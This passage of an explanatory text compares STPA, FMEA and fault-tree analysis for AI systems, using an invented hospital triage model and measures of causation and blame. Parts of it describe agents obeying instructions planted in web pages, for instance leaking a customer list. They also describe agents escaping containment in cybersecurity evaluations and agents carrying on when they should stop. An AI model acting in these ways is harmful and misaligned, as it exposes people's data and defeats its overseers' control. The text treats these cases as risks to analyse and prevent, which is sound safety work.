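Barrett and colleagues tried their list of causes on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They left management and regulators out of the detailed analysis, although several causes on the list begin there. An analyst who used only their simple diagram would learn that the supervisor lacked proper constraints, but not who should have supplied them.

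Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a larger arrangement, in which engineers at a leading AI company use an AI agent to write code. They reconstructed a typical company from public documents and analysed it in three ways. Using a method for checking early design documents, they found that the documents assigned four tasks to nobody in particular: maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risks, pausing or restricting the AI, and reporting incidents. The documents also named someone who could expand the AI's use but nobody who could cut it back.

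The STPA identified timing hazards. For example, the company's safety staff might shut down an agent only after it had done damage, because approval was slow or the warning was still in a queue. A third method, for studying everyday variation in work, suggested how good controls could weaken without any of them failing. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. Each change is reasonable, but together they reduce the margin of safety.

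Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so a company may well have people in charge of the four unassigned tasks. They also did not establish that the hazards occur in practice. But outsiders cannot hold someone to account for a task if they cannot find out who is responsible for it, and California law already imposes duties that correspond to two of the unassigned tasks.

### How STPA compares with FMEA

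Leveson and Thomas claim that in all of the many comparisons between their method, STPA, and older methods, STPA found every cause that the others found and many more, and cost much less. For evidence, they refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on the method.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports a more modest claim. Participants who applied STPA to safety-critical software scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, and 21% higher than those who used fault trees. But they took 22 minutes longer on average than the FMEA users and 28 minutes longer than the fault tree users. All these differences were statistically significant. The experiment found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use.

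So STPA was somewhat more effective and clearly slower, which contradicts the handbook's claim about cost. Leveson and Thomas could reply that the real savings come later, when a company avoids redesigning a finished product. That is plausible, but an experiment that times only the analysis cannot test that claim.

A comparison of how many hazards each method finds would be hard to interpret, because teams using the same method can get different results. When two hospital groups used FMEA on the same antibiotics, the second listed 33 failures that the first had missed. If the second group had used STPA, readers might easily have credited the method with all 33. A fair comparison needs many teams for each method.

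The count also depends on how much detail analysts put in the diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared ordinary STPA with a version called DeepSTPA, which adds the development process and the inner functions of a machine-learning component. As expected, DeepSTPA found more hazards, causes and remedies, because it had more commands to examine. It was also more complex and took longer. An FMEA team could likewise lengthen its list by dividing the system into smaller parts.

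The methods are good at different things. FMEA quickly identifies the shortage of letters about a rare cancer in the invented model's training data, and someone who can add more. STPA is more likely to reveal that the managers have no way of knowing whether the review works. A hospital that can use only one method should probably choose FMEA if it knows less about the model, and STPA if it knows less about its own arrangements.

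### What practitioners expected

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues asked 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies what they thought of the two methods. Most liked the idea of a structured process, because their own was improvised. They valued FMEA's ordered steps, and they liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose, and that it reveals several places where a company could intervene.

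But participants expected trouble inside their companies. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and an analysis can delay a launch. One product manager said that both methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies might need to hire a new type of person. Participants thought STPA would need more training and more cooperation between teams, partly because colleagues preferred to reason linearly from cause to effect. Some doubted that a diagram of commands and feedback could represent social life accurately, and others asked how they would apply either method to a general-purpose model with no fixed use.

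The participants were giving first impressions after about five minutes' introduction to each method, and only two of them were engineers. Their accounts of their own workplaces, which they knew well, are more reliable. They said it was often unclear who had to check a dataset that several products used. A programme manager described teams that decided for themselves what was fair enough, and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" A research scientist said it was very hard to get people to write down a model of the entire system, which is STPA's second step.

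### Who carries the burden of a fix

That worry is close to the central complaint of *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model performs. The title alludes to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. Kroll and colleagues think AI companies now do something similar.

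Their argument starts from the familiar point that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. But AI companies concentrate on components: they train models to behave better, test them on benchmarks and add filters. They leave others to deal with the remaining danger, such as the developers who build a product on the model or the staff who monitor it. If a medical chatbot recommends a harmful drug, the hospital blames the nurse whose job was to check the recommendation, even though the nurse may have lacked the time and information to do so. Factory owners similarly blamed workers for injuries until designers built machines that would not run unless the worker first took the required safety step.

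The argument is convincing for safeguards that rely on someone else to check the system's work. In the invented hospital, "clinician reviews every mark" moves work and blame from the company to the clinician. The argument is less convincing for component fixes in general. If the company retrains the model on more letters about rare cancers, the clinician has fewer mistakes to catch and no new duties. Kroll and colleagues do not dismiss such work, but their evidence is a set of cases in which responsibility moved downwards, and they do not measure how often technical fixes shift responsibility this way.

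Defenders of component-level work can also object, first, that the alternative takes a lot of work. The experiment and the interviews both support this objection, and the work grows with the size of the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues kept their diagram simple because a full model of one company's controls would have been too dense to use. A small hospital might only manage a rough diagram and an afternoon with the managers. That could still be worthwhile, since a four-row table is enough to show the missing feedback in the invented hospital.

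A second objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. The antibiotic study found the same problem with FMEA, so this is a poor reason to prefer component methods. But in STPA the analyst also decides whose conduct to examine. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around whatever the designers can partly control. A software company that followed this advice could reasonably leave out the regulator, the hospital's finance director and perhaps its own board. Kroll and colleagues admit that an analysis is valid only within its frame, and that people may mistake a completed analysis for a safe system.

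The most serious objection to STPA is that it may spread responsibility too thinly. If the clinician, the managers, the company and the regulator could all have prevented a harm, each can blame the other three. Kroll and colleagues invite this criticism when they write that "responsibility for accidents vests with the system as a whole". A patient cannot get an apology or compensation from a system. Leveson and Thomas recognise the danger and warn that two controllers in charge of the same process may each assume that the other is acting.

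Their remedy is to write down a separate responsibility for each controller, link it to a constraint, and check the list for gaps and conflicts. In their aircraft example, the crew decides when to brake and the control unit prevents skids. In the invented hospital, the managers would be responsible for protecting the clinician's review time, and the clinician for reading each letter within that time. These duties are narrower than "patient safety", so it is easier to tell whether someone has neglected them. The analysis also reveals existing gaps where nobody has a duty, as with the four tasks that Carlucci and colleagues found.

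Even a complete list of duties does not rank them. Suppose that the managers moved the clinician to another clinic, the clinician skimmed the remaining letters, the regulator had approved the tool too early, and an urgent letter went unnoticed. All three broke a rule that the analysts had written for them, but the diagram does not show which breach led to the missed letter. The rules may not bind anyone either, because analysts can write rules for a regulator without having any power to impose them.

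## Failure modes of AI systems and the harms they lead to

Both FMEA and STPA depend on an analyst thinking of the ways a system could go wrong. For a trained model, which has no long record of past failures, analysts can start from lists that researchers have compiled from experiments, bug reports and incidents. Many of these lists describe the failures but not the people they harm.

### From cause to signal to safeguard

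One of the fullest lists is the AI-FMEA by Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. It has twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, signals that would reveal it, and safeguards. Here are six of them, slightly simplified and labelled by where the trouble starts:

| Origin | Failure mode | Typical causes | Signals | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs or their meaning drift away from the training data | New users, sensors or policies | Changed inputs; errors on known test cases | Monitoring; retesting; cautious routing |
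| Training | Model is too confident | Training goal that doesn't match the task | Confident errors | Adjusting confidence scores; referring doubtful cases to a person |
| Tools | An outside tool fails | Timeout; changed interface | Sudden rise in tool errors | Health checks; automatic cut-offs |
| Agent's behaviour | Unsafe action | Vague instructions; too many permissions | Attempted destructive command | Fewer permissions; independent check; undo |
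| Attack | Agent obeys planted instructions | Poisoned web pages or memory | Text of doubtful origin | Isolation; checks on sources; simulated attacks |
| Governance | Agent gets out of a test environment | Safeguards reduced for the test | Traffic crossing the boundary | List of permitted destinations; automatic isolation |

As an example of the data row, suppose the invented hospital starts receiving letters from a new group of family doctors, whose software puts the symptoms at the end. A shift in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each letter inside the model, can show that the letters have changed, but not that the marks are wrong. The hospital can also look for errors on sentinel cases, which are letters whose correct mark it already knows. It has to add some of the new letters to this set, because the model may still mark the old ones correctly. If errors rise while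 the letters look the same, the meaning of "urgent" may have changed, perhaps because specialists adopted a new guideline. The hospital can then retest the model and send doubtful letters to the clinician without a mark.

The row on unsafe actions applies to agents. An agent with permission to delete any file and vague instructions about which files are old may try to delete the wrong ones. A monitor can detect the attempt before the command runs, and a separate program that the agent cannot switch off can block it or ask a person to confirm. Pan and colleagues advise companies to specify an agent's work as carefully as they would a junior operator's, but to restrict its authority as they would an untrusted account's.

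A serious incident can involve several failure modes. In recent cybersecurity evaluations, agents got past their containment and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues divide such an incident into four levels: the agent found a way out to the network, it carried on when it should have stopped, it acted on systems it had no authority to touch, and oversight of the test was weak. Different people could have stopped the incident at each level.

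The list is weakest on human use. None of its twelve rows covers a person accepting a wrong output, although Pan and colleagues discuss people who trust machines too readily and describe a technician who follows an outdated maintenance procedure retrieved by an assistant. The table also has no columns for effects, severity or the person who must act, so a team that copied it into a worksheet would still have to work out who is harmed.

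### The training pipeline as a production line

Car factories use process FMEA, a version of FMEA that examines the steps of making a part instead of the part itself. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of whom work at the autonomous vehicle developer Torc Robotics, apply it to making a model. They divide the work into eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data; training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model; and studying feedback from its use.

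The template comes with failure modes, causes and good practices already filled in for each step, and it keeps the usual columns for scores, actions and an owner. The team uses guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to think of causes. At the preprocessing step, for example, "missing" suggests that someone handled missing values badly, which can bias the model. The suggested remedy is a standard procedure for cleaning data.

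The benefit of a process FMEA is clearest when one cause has several possible explanations. In the worksheet for the invented hospital, the cause of a missed cancer was a shortage of training letters. Analysts doing a process FMEA would ask how the shortage arose, and each possible explanation has a different owner. Perhaps nobody requested letters about rare cancers, someone requested them but the hospitals supplying the data sent only a few, or an engineer deleted them during validation. Schmitt and colleagues recommend automated checks for outliers at that step, but a letter about a rare cancer looks like an outlier, so a careless check could remove the examples most needed for training.

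Mistakes at later steps can also cause failures. If the validation data derive from the training data, a model can pass validation and still do badly on new cases. Schmitt and colleagues also advise against letting a deployed model keep learning, because nobody will have tested what it learns.

Some of the remedies fit their causes poorly. The template's remedy for inadequate feature engineering (the choice of what information to give the model) is better documentation, which would help someone find the mistake later but wouldn't prevent it. Schmitt and colleagues left a worked demonstration to future research, so their paper offers a plausible proposal but no evidence that it prevents failures. A company that builds on another developer's general model, as the software company in the invented hospital does, cannot fill in most of the early steps.

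### Which groups each failure harms

A list of failures can hide who suffers from them, especially when it relies on averages. Quality Digest suggests that makers of AI medical devices base the occurrence score on validation data, so that 94% accuracy means a failure rate of about 6%. This works only if every error matters equally. If 60 of every 1,000 letters to the invented hospital were urgent, a model that marked every letter routine would be 94% accurate and would miss every urgent patient.

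*FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) proposes a variant in which analysts name the user groups that each failure affects. The paper contrasts this with impact assessments that help regulators give an entire system a single risk level. The method also builds fairness into the likelihood and severity scores. Li and Chignell define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, an idea from philosophy. Under this definition, equally strong claims should be satisfied to the same degree, and stronger claims to a greater degree.

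Suppose the invented hospital has 1,000 urgent patients a year, of whom 100 are over 70. The model misses 45 of the 900 younger patients and 20 of the 100 older ones, whose letters tend to describe several conditions at once. The overall miss rate is 6.5%, but the rate for older patients is 20%, four times the 5% rate for younger ones. Older patients have at least as strong a claim to a prompt appointment, so the failure is unfair as well as dangerous. An analyst would give the failure a separate row for older patients, with its own scores and action.

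This definition of fairness requires someone to judge how strong each claim is, although Li and Chignell call the definition objective. For example, if a cancer usually advances faster in younger patients, someone has to decide whether they have a stronger claim to be seen first. The definition also cannot replace an assessment of severity, because the hospital could equalise the two miss rates by making the model worse for younger patients. That would be fairer by this definition but would harm more people.

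Analysts also have to know which groups to look for. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) requires documentation of groups that a system's outputs could disadvantage, described by sensitive characteristics present in the data. A hospital that doesn't record its patients' first language would therefore not discover that the model does badly on letters about people who needed an interpreter. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) has experts on bias and, where relevant, other subjects discuss their differing judgments of likelihood and impact until they agree. The discussion may identify a group missing from the data, but a worksheet that records only the consensus will not show that anyone objected.

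The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends FMEA for finding ethical risks early, but warns that it cannot detect complex system-level ethical failures. Splitting rows by group doesn't solve that problem, because each row still covers only one failure.

### Sources, failures and harms of AI agents

Risk lists for AI agents often mix different kinds of entry. *AgentDoG* criticizes earlier lists for putting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, alongside unauthorized access. Prompt injection is a source of risk, while unauthorized access is one of its possible results. AgentDoG therefore uses separate lists of eight sources, fourteen failure modes and ten kinds of harm, and gives every unsafe event a label from each.

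Suppose an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends a company's customer list to a stranger. The source is indirect prompt injection, the failure mode is unauthorized disclosure, and the harm is a loss of privacy. If the instructions had made the agent buy something worthless, the source would be the same, but the failure mode would be an unconfirmed action and the harm would be financial. An analyst using a flat list might label both events "prompt injection" and miss that a spending limit would prevent only the purchase.

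The distinction is hard to maintain, even in the paper that proposes it. AgentDoG's introduction treats unauthorized access as a harm, but its next section treats it as agent behaviour, which would make it a failure mode. AgentDoG also lists flawed reasoning as both a source and a failure mode. When an agent reasons badly without outside influence, the two labels describe the same event.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) present a larger taxonomy that divides failures differently. They drew 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs.

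| | AgentDoG | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Artificial examples generated from the lists | Research papers and public bug reports |
| Origin of the failure | 8 sources | The agent, something outside it, or both |
| What went wrong | 14 failure modes | 65 types |
| Where in the task | No label | 5 stages and 6 capabilities |
| Harm | 10 kinds | No label |

Li and colleagues are better at showing who should make a repair. For example, if an agent's request to an outside tool fails because the agent invented part of the request, its designers need to fix the agent. If the request was valid and the tool was down, they should look at the tool or the connection to it. In the most common group of GitHub failures, which happened while agents were carrying out actions, 61% began outside the agent. Li and colleagues examined 50 of these failures and found a visible repair for 17.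 Programmers had repaired all ten of the outside failures outside the agent, and four of the seven agent failures within it.

Failures of outside tools made up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers, whereas planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub records and 8.1% of those from papers. Planning failures may be underreported on GitHub, because programmers notice when a tool returns an error but may never see the reasoning behind a poor plan. An analyst should therefore consult both kinds of record and treat neither set of percentages as a failure rate.

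The taxonomy also has no label for harm, so a broken tool that delays a demonstration counts the same as one that loses a patient's test results. AgentDoG does label harms, but its examples are artificial and deliberately balanced across the categories, so they cannot show which harms are common.

### What 1,331 incidents reveal

Incident reports connect failures to harms that people have suffered. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* draws on incidents from three public databases, mostly the one run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It includes incidents in which AI was materially involved, at least one affected person was under 18, and the report had enough detail to identify a harm and a failure. Two researchers independently labelled each incident with one harm to individuals, one harm to the wider population or institutions, and the failure mode most directly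 involved, then discussed their disagreements.

Failures in how people deployed and governed the systems accounted for 779 incidents, misuse for 297, the model's own behaviour for 196 and the handling of private data for 59. The most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, was a violation of contextual norms, in which a system broke expectations about safety, age or consent in the setting where people used it. For example, Snap's chatbot My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

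The most common pair was a violation of contextual norms with harm to a child's dignity or identity, which occurred 147 times. The same failure mode occurred with psychological harm 117 times. The researchers warn that these counts record associations, not causes. The pairs are common mainly because the failure mode and the harms are each common on their own. Violations of contextual norms appeared in 398 of the 1,331 incidents and dignity harms in 475, so the two would occur together about 398 × 475 ÷ 1,331 = 142 times even if they were unrelated. Psychological harm appeared in 409 incidents, so the expected number for that pair is 122, slightly more than the researchers found.

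The link between malicious use and sexualisation or sexual exploitation stands out more. Malicious use was the failure mode in 100 of the 447 incidents involving this harm, compared with about 77 expected if the two were unrelated. In one such incident in 2023, school students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates and shared them.

Choosing only one failure per incident also affects the totals. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The researchers labelled this a failure of the model's reliability because that was most directly involved, but they noted that no person had to confirm the alert before the police responded. If they had chosen the failure that was easiest to prevent, they might have put the incident under governance.

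Two researchers independently labelled the failure modes in a sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement score was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, only scores above 0.80 support firm conclusions. The researchers disagreed most over closely related labels, such as violations of contextual norms and breaches of governance rules. These labels belong to the same broad group, so the finding that deployment failures outnumber model failures is probably more reliable than the counts for single failure modes.

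### Writing a harm precisely

"The model may be biased against some patients" is too vague for anyone to act on. A useful entry identifies the people harmed, what happens to them, how bad it is, whether anyone can reverse it and which failure leads to it. The invented hospital might write:

> Patients over 70 with several conditions wait up to three months longer for a cancer diagnosis, because the model considers only the first condition in the letter and the clinician accepts its mark. For most, the harm is some delay and anxiety. In the worst credible case, the cancer becomes incurable. If staff find the wrong mark within two weeks, they can still offer a prompt appointment.

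The people harmed may not be users, so an analyst who starts with a list of users would leave them out. The girls in Almendralejo never opened the app, so neither an on-screen warning nor an age check would have protected them from an adult user.

An average alone doesn't adequately describe severity because, as Pan and colleagues note, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. The total delay is the same whether a hundred patients each wait one extra day or one patient waits a hundred extra days, but only the hundred-day wait is likely to make someone miss the chance of a cure. The hospital's entry therefore includes both the usual outcome and the worst credible one.

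Whether staff can reverse a harm often depends on when they discover it. A wrong mark is easy to correct on the first day but may be impossible to make up for after three months, so the hospital has a deadline for its checks. The harm to the girls in Almendralejo probably could not be undone once the pictures began to circulate, so safeguards had to work before then.

An analysis should link a failure to a harm through a sequence of steps that others can check. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that analysts need both a scenario that leads from hazard to harm and an estimate of how likely and severe that harm is. They criticize AI companies for measuring mainly what their models can do. A high score on a test of hacking skill is only one input to such an estimate, because analysts can't tell from it who would use the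 model, against whom or with what result.

### When people dispute the failure itself

All of this assumes that people can recognise a failure, which is hard without a complete specification. Suppose a letter to the invented hospital describes tiredness and slight weight loss. The model marks it routine, as half of the hospital's specialists would, and the patient turns out to have cancer. The family will call that classification a failure, and the software company will disagree.

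Evaluators often disagree about whether an AI agent behaved unsafely. For AgentDoG's test set, researchers asked four language models whether each of 500 recorded agent tasks contained unsafe behaviour. The models disagreed on 227, and human experts then decided those cases. Better models might agree more often, but they could still all be applying the wrong standard.

Pan and colleagues reply that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a defined operating domain and evidence that matches both. The domain, which they call an operational envelope, specifies who will use the system, with what inputs and tools, and under what conditions. The invented hospital might limit the model to typed letters about adults and send every other letter straight to the clinician. It might define a failure as marking a letter routine when at least two of three specialists, reading only that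 letter, would call it urgent. Marking the tired patient's letter routine might then not count as a failure, but everyone would have known the rule beforehand.

Written definitions improve agreement. When Li and colleagues first tried their taxonomy, agreement on labels was only about 0.3 to 0.4. After they rewrote the definitions and the rules for borderline cases, agreement between two people working independently was 0.65 on the types of GitHub failure.

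But a clear definition of failure can count the wrong events. Companies that test self-driving cars in California report disengagements, when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from four companies and divided them by miles driven, so they could track each company's rate over time. Disengagements are easy to count but need not involve harm, and a cautious safety driver who takes over early will raise the total. Pan and colleagues also count an AI's decision to refer a doubtful case to a person as a success. Under that rule alone, a model that referred every letter to the clinician would never fail, so the hospital would also need to limit referrals.

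Limiting the domain a system is meant for can also shift responsibility. The software company could exclude letters that mention more than one condition from that domain, which would improve its results and leave the hospital with the hardest patients. That is reasonable if the software detects such letters and leaves them unmarked. If the exclusion appears only in a manual, the model will still mark them, and the company can say the hospital misused the software.

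An agreed definition does not reveal failure modes that nobody has thought of, and analysts cannot find them by examining a trained model part by part. Good questions help a little. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* adapts a method from computer security and has analysts ask what a component must not do, how someone could abuse it, and what has gone wrong with it before.

Analysts can also update the list as they learn. Touzet and colleagues recommend revising risk models after new evaluations, incidents and simulated attacks. Schmitt and colleagues propose that a team repeat all eleven steps after a failure in use and add whatever the template lacked. Pan and colleagues use a reporting system called FRACAS, in which staff record each failure, analyse it, correct the cause and check whether the failure becomes rarer. Pan and colleagues also propose retesting the affected parts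 whenever a model, prompt or tool changes.

Li and colleagues tested how quickly their taxonomy goes out of date by freezing it and applying it to 69 failures from papers published later. All but one fitted an existing type, and the exception, called context collapse, may need a new one. This is encouraging, but a taxonomy with 65 types, including some catch-all ones, will fit most failures. The test also covered only failures that researchers had noticed and published.

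Updating from incidents has the same limit, because most harms have to become visible before anyone reports them. According to the study of children's incidents, slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event that a journalist or regulator would record. In the hypothetical hospital, doctors who find a patient's cancer late may never learn that a model once marked the patient's letter as routine. To find those cases, someone would have to check how the model marked the letter for each late diagnosis.

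## Tracing a harm back to its causes

Once someone finds a late diagnosis, the hospital has to trace the delay back to its causes. Fault tree analysis is the standard engineering method for this. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the US Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and asks what could cause it. The analyst repeats the question for each cause until reaching events whose probability can be estimated. Unlike FMEA, which considers failures one at a time, a fault tree also covers failures that cause harm only in combination.

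### A tree for the missed patient

For the invented hospital, the top event is "urgent patient not seen in time". Four basic events could contribute to it. The probabilities are invented too, and apply to each urgent letter:

| Symbol | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| L | The hospital loses the letter | 0.0005 |
| M | The model marks the letter routine | 0.02 |
| R | The reviewing clinician misses the model's error | 0.1 |
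| W | No reviewer is on duty | 0.05 |

A lost letter is enough to delay the patient. A wrong mark is not, because someone also has to fail to correct it, either by missing the error or by not being there. In symbols:

Top event = L or (M and (R or W))

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives

Top event = L or (M and R) or (M and W)

The three terms are the tree's minimal cut sets: {L}, {M, R} and {M, W}. A cut set is a group of events that together are enough to produce the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event means the rest are no longer enough. The set {L, M} is a cut set but not minimal, because losing the letter is enough without the model's error.

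Engineers usually look first for cut sets with a single member, since nothing stands between that event and the harm. Here it is {L}, so the hospital might ask family doctors to call if they hear nothing within a week. But the likeliest route to harm may be a longer one. To estimate the total probability, the analyst multiplies the probabilities within each set and adds the results:

0.0005 + (0.02 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.0035

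That is 35 missed patients for every 10,000 urgent letters, and 30 of them involve an error by the model. The sum uses the rare-event approximation, which slightly overstates the total because it counts overlapping cases more than once. The exact figure is about 0.0034.

### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.1 assumes that the reviewer is no more likely to miss an urgent letter when the model has already marked it routine. Suppose the hospital got the figure of 0.1 by giving reviewers a pile of unmarked letters. In daily work they see the mark first, and after months of mostly correct marks they may stop reading closely. If they come to trust the model and miss half its errors, the total becomes

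0.0005 + (0.02 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 0.05) = 0.0115

The hospital now misses more than three times as many patients, although the model and the staffing haven't changed. The tree should use the chance that a reviewer misses an error *given that the model has made one*, which a test on unmarked letters doesn't measure.

The two failures might occur together even without misplaced trust, because a badly written letter can mislead both the model and the clinician. Hiding the mark until the clinician has decided would address the misplaced trust but not the bad letters. A second reviewer would also help less if both reviewers tended to miss the same errors. If two reviewers each missed a tenth of the errors independently, they would both miss only one in a hundred, and the total would fall to 0.0017. If the second reviewer always approved what the first had approved, the total would stay at 0.0035.

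Dependence can even cancel out an improvement to the model. Suppose the software company halves the model's error rate to 0.01. If reviewers stay as careful as before, the total falls to 0.002. But if the better model makes them complacent and they miss a quarter of its errors instead of a tenth, the total is 0.0035. If they miss half, it is 0.006, and the hospital misses more patients than it did with the old model. The hospital could test for complacency by slipping some wrongly marked letters into the ordinary pile and counting how many the reviewers catch.

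### Which events count as causes

After a harm, investigators need to know which of the events that happened were causes, not how probable those events were. Under the usual "but-for" test, an event is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. If the model marked an urgent letter routine on a day when no reviewer was on duty, both the wrong mark and the reviewer's absence were causes. The patient would have been seen if the model had marked the letter correctly or an alert reviewer had been on duty.

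The but-for test gives the wrong answer when the events that occurred were more than enough to produce the harm. Suppose the model marks a patient's letter as routine, no reviewer is on duty, and the hospital then loses the letter. If any one of these events had not happened, the patient would still have waited too long, so the test implies that none of them caused the delay.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that avoids this result. Under it, an event is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions that were all actually present. Losing the letter was sufficient by itself, and the model's error and the reviewer's absence were sufficient only together, so all three are causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) cites later attempts by computer scientists to express Wright's test in formal causal models.

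A minimal cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the harm, but would not be if any one of them were removed. An analyst who has drawn a fault tree has therefore already done much of the analysis needed to identify candidate causes. The investigator crosses out any set containing an event that did not happen, which here eliminates {M, R} because no reviewer read the letter. Every event in the remaining sets is a candidate cause, though courts apply further tests before they hold anyone liable for it.

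The events are only candidates because an ordinary fault tree doesn't record when events happen. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* includes a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first. A model in which the bottle breaks if either of them throws counts both throws as causes. To give the obvious answer, that only Suzy broke it, the model needs extra variables for whose rock hits the bottle. The hospital's tree resembles the simpler model. If the hospital lost the letter four months after it arrived, when the cancer was already incurable, the loss did no further harm, but {L} would still be on the investigator's list. The investigator needs a dated record of events to remove it.

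### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Under most definitions of causation, something either is a cause of an outcome or is not. Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure that could distinguish someone who voted for the winner in a 6–5 election from someone who did so in an 11–0 election. Both votes contributed to the win, but changing one vote would have changed the result only in the 6–5 election.

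They define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this event. An event that isn't a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides to bring the vote to 6–5, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote were 1,001–0, it would be 1/501.

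These numbers can add up to more than 1, as they do in the close election, where the six voters' degrees total 6. When the hospital's model marks a letter routine and the reviewer misses the error, each failure has a degree of 1. Adding a second reviewer who also misses the error does not reduce anyone's responsibility in this sense. All three failures have a degree of 1, because correcting any one of them would have saved the appointment.

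An unrelated failure does reduce the degree of responsibility. In the case where the hospital also lost the letter, each of the three events scores 1/2. The managers who left the shift unstaffed now have half the degree of responsibility they would otherwise have had, only because someone else made a separate mistake, even though their own conduct was the same. An investigator can therefore use the measure to assess how an outcome depended on events, but not how well or badly people behaved.

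The answer also depends on how the analyst builds the model. Suzy's throw has a degree of either 1 or 1/2, based on whether the analyst may consider a world in which Billy throws and misses, even though he is a perfect shot in the story. Still, the measure has some support as a description of how people think. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct one.

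Engineers can apply the same formula to good outcomes. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a degree of 1 for a good outcome has no backup. When everything in the hospital goes well, keeping the letter safe has a degree of 1 for the patient being seen in time, and the model's correct mark has a degree of 1/2. In a fault tree like this one, the degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal cut set that contains the component's failure.

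Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately because their definition of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. The degree of blame for an action is its average degree of responsibility across the situations that the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

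Blame can depend more on what a person *should* have known than on what they knew. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug with fatal side effects. If the doctor did not know of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the side effects were well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high when measured against what the doctor should have known.

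The same calculation works for a manager in the invented hospital who leaves the review unstaffed while 50 urgent letters arrive. If the manager believes that the model never makes mistakes, the degree of blame for any missed patient is 0. But suppose the supplier's test report, unread on the manager's desk, gives the error rate as 2%. If the errors are independent and a reviewer would have caught them all, the chance of at least one missed patient is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and that is the manager's degree of blame relative to the report. The formula can't determine which state of knowledge to use, so someone has to decide whether a manager ought to read such reports. Chockler and Halpern also leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, which they accept are necessary for moral judgments.

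### The decisive error in a team of AI agents

Developers of AI agents face a practical version of this problem. In a multi-agent system, language-model agents pass work to one another. One might plan, another search the web, and a third check the answer. When the answer is wrong, the log may contain dozens of steps and several mistakes, and the developers want to know which mistake to fix.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that later researchers have widely adopted. The decisive error in a failed run is the earliest mistaken action by an agent that, if replaced with a correct one, would have made the run succeed. The steps before the replacement stay as they were, and later steps can change in response.

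This is the but-for test with a tie-breaking rule, and it has the same weakness. If two agents independently make errors that would each ruin the answer, correcting only one still leaves the answer wrong, so the run has no decisive error.

The definition also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the first mistake would rescue almost any run, even if that mistake was trivial. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead reruns the later steps, so the agents can make new mistakes or repeat old ones.

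Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test whether language models could find the decisive errors in 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step at fault, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. GPT-4o matched the experts' label for the agent in 53.5% of cases and for the step in 14.2%.

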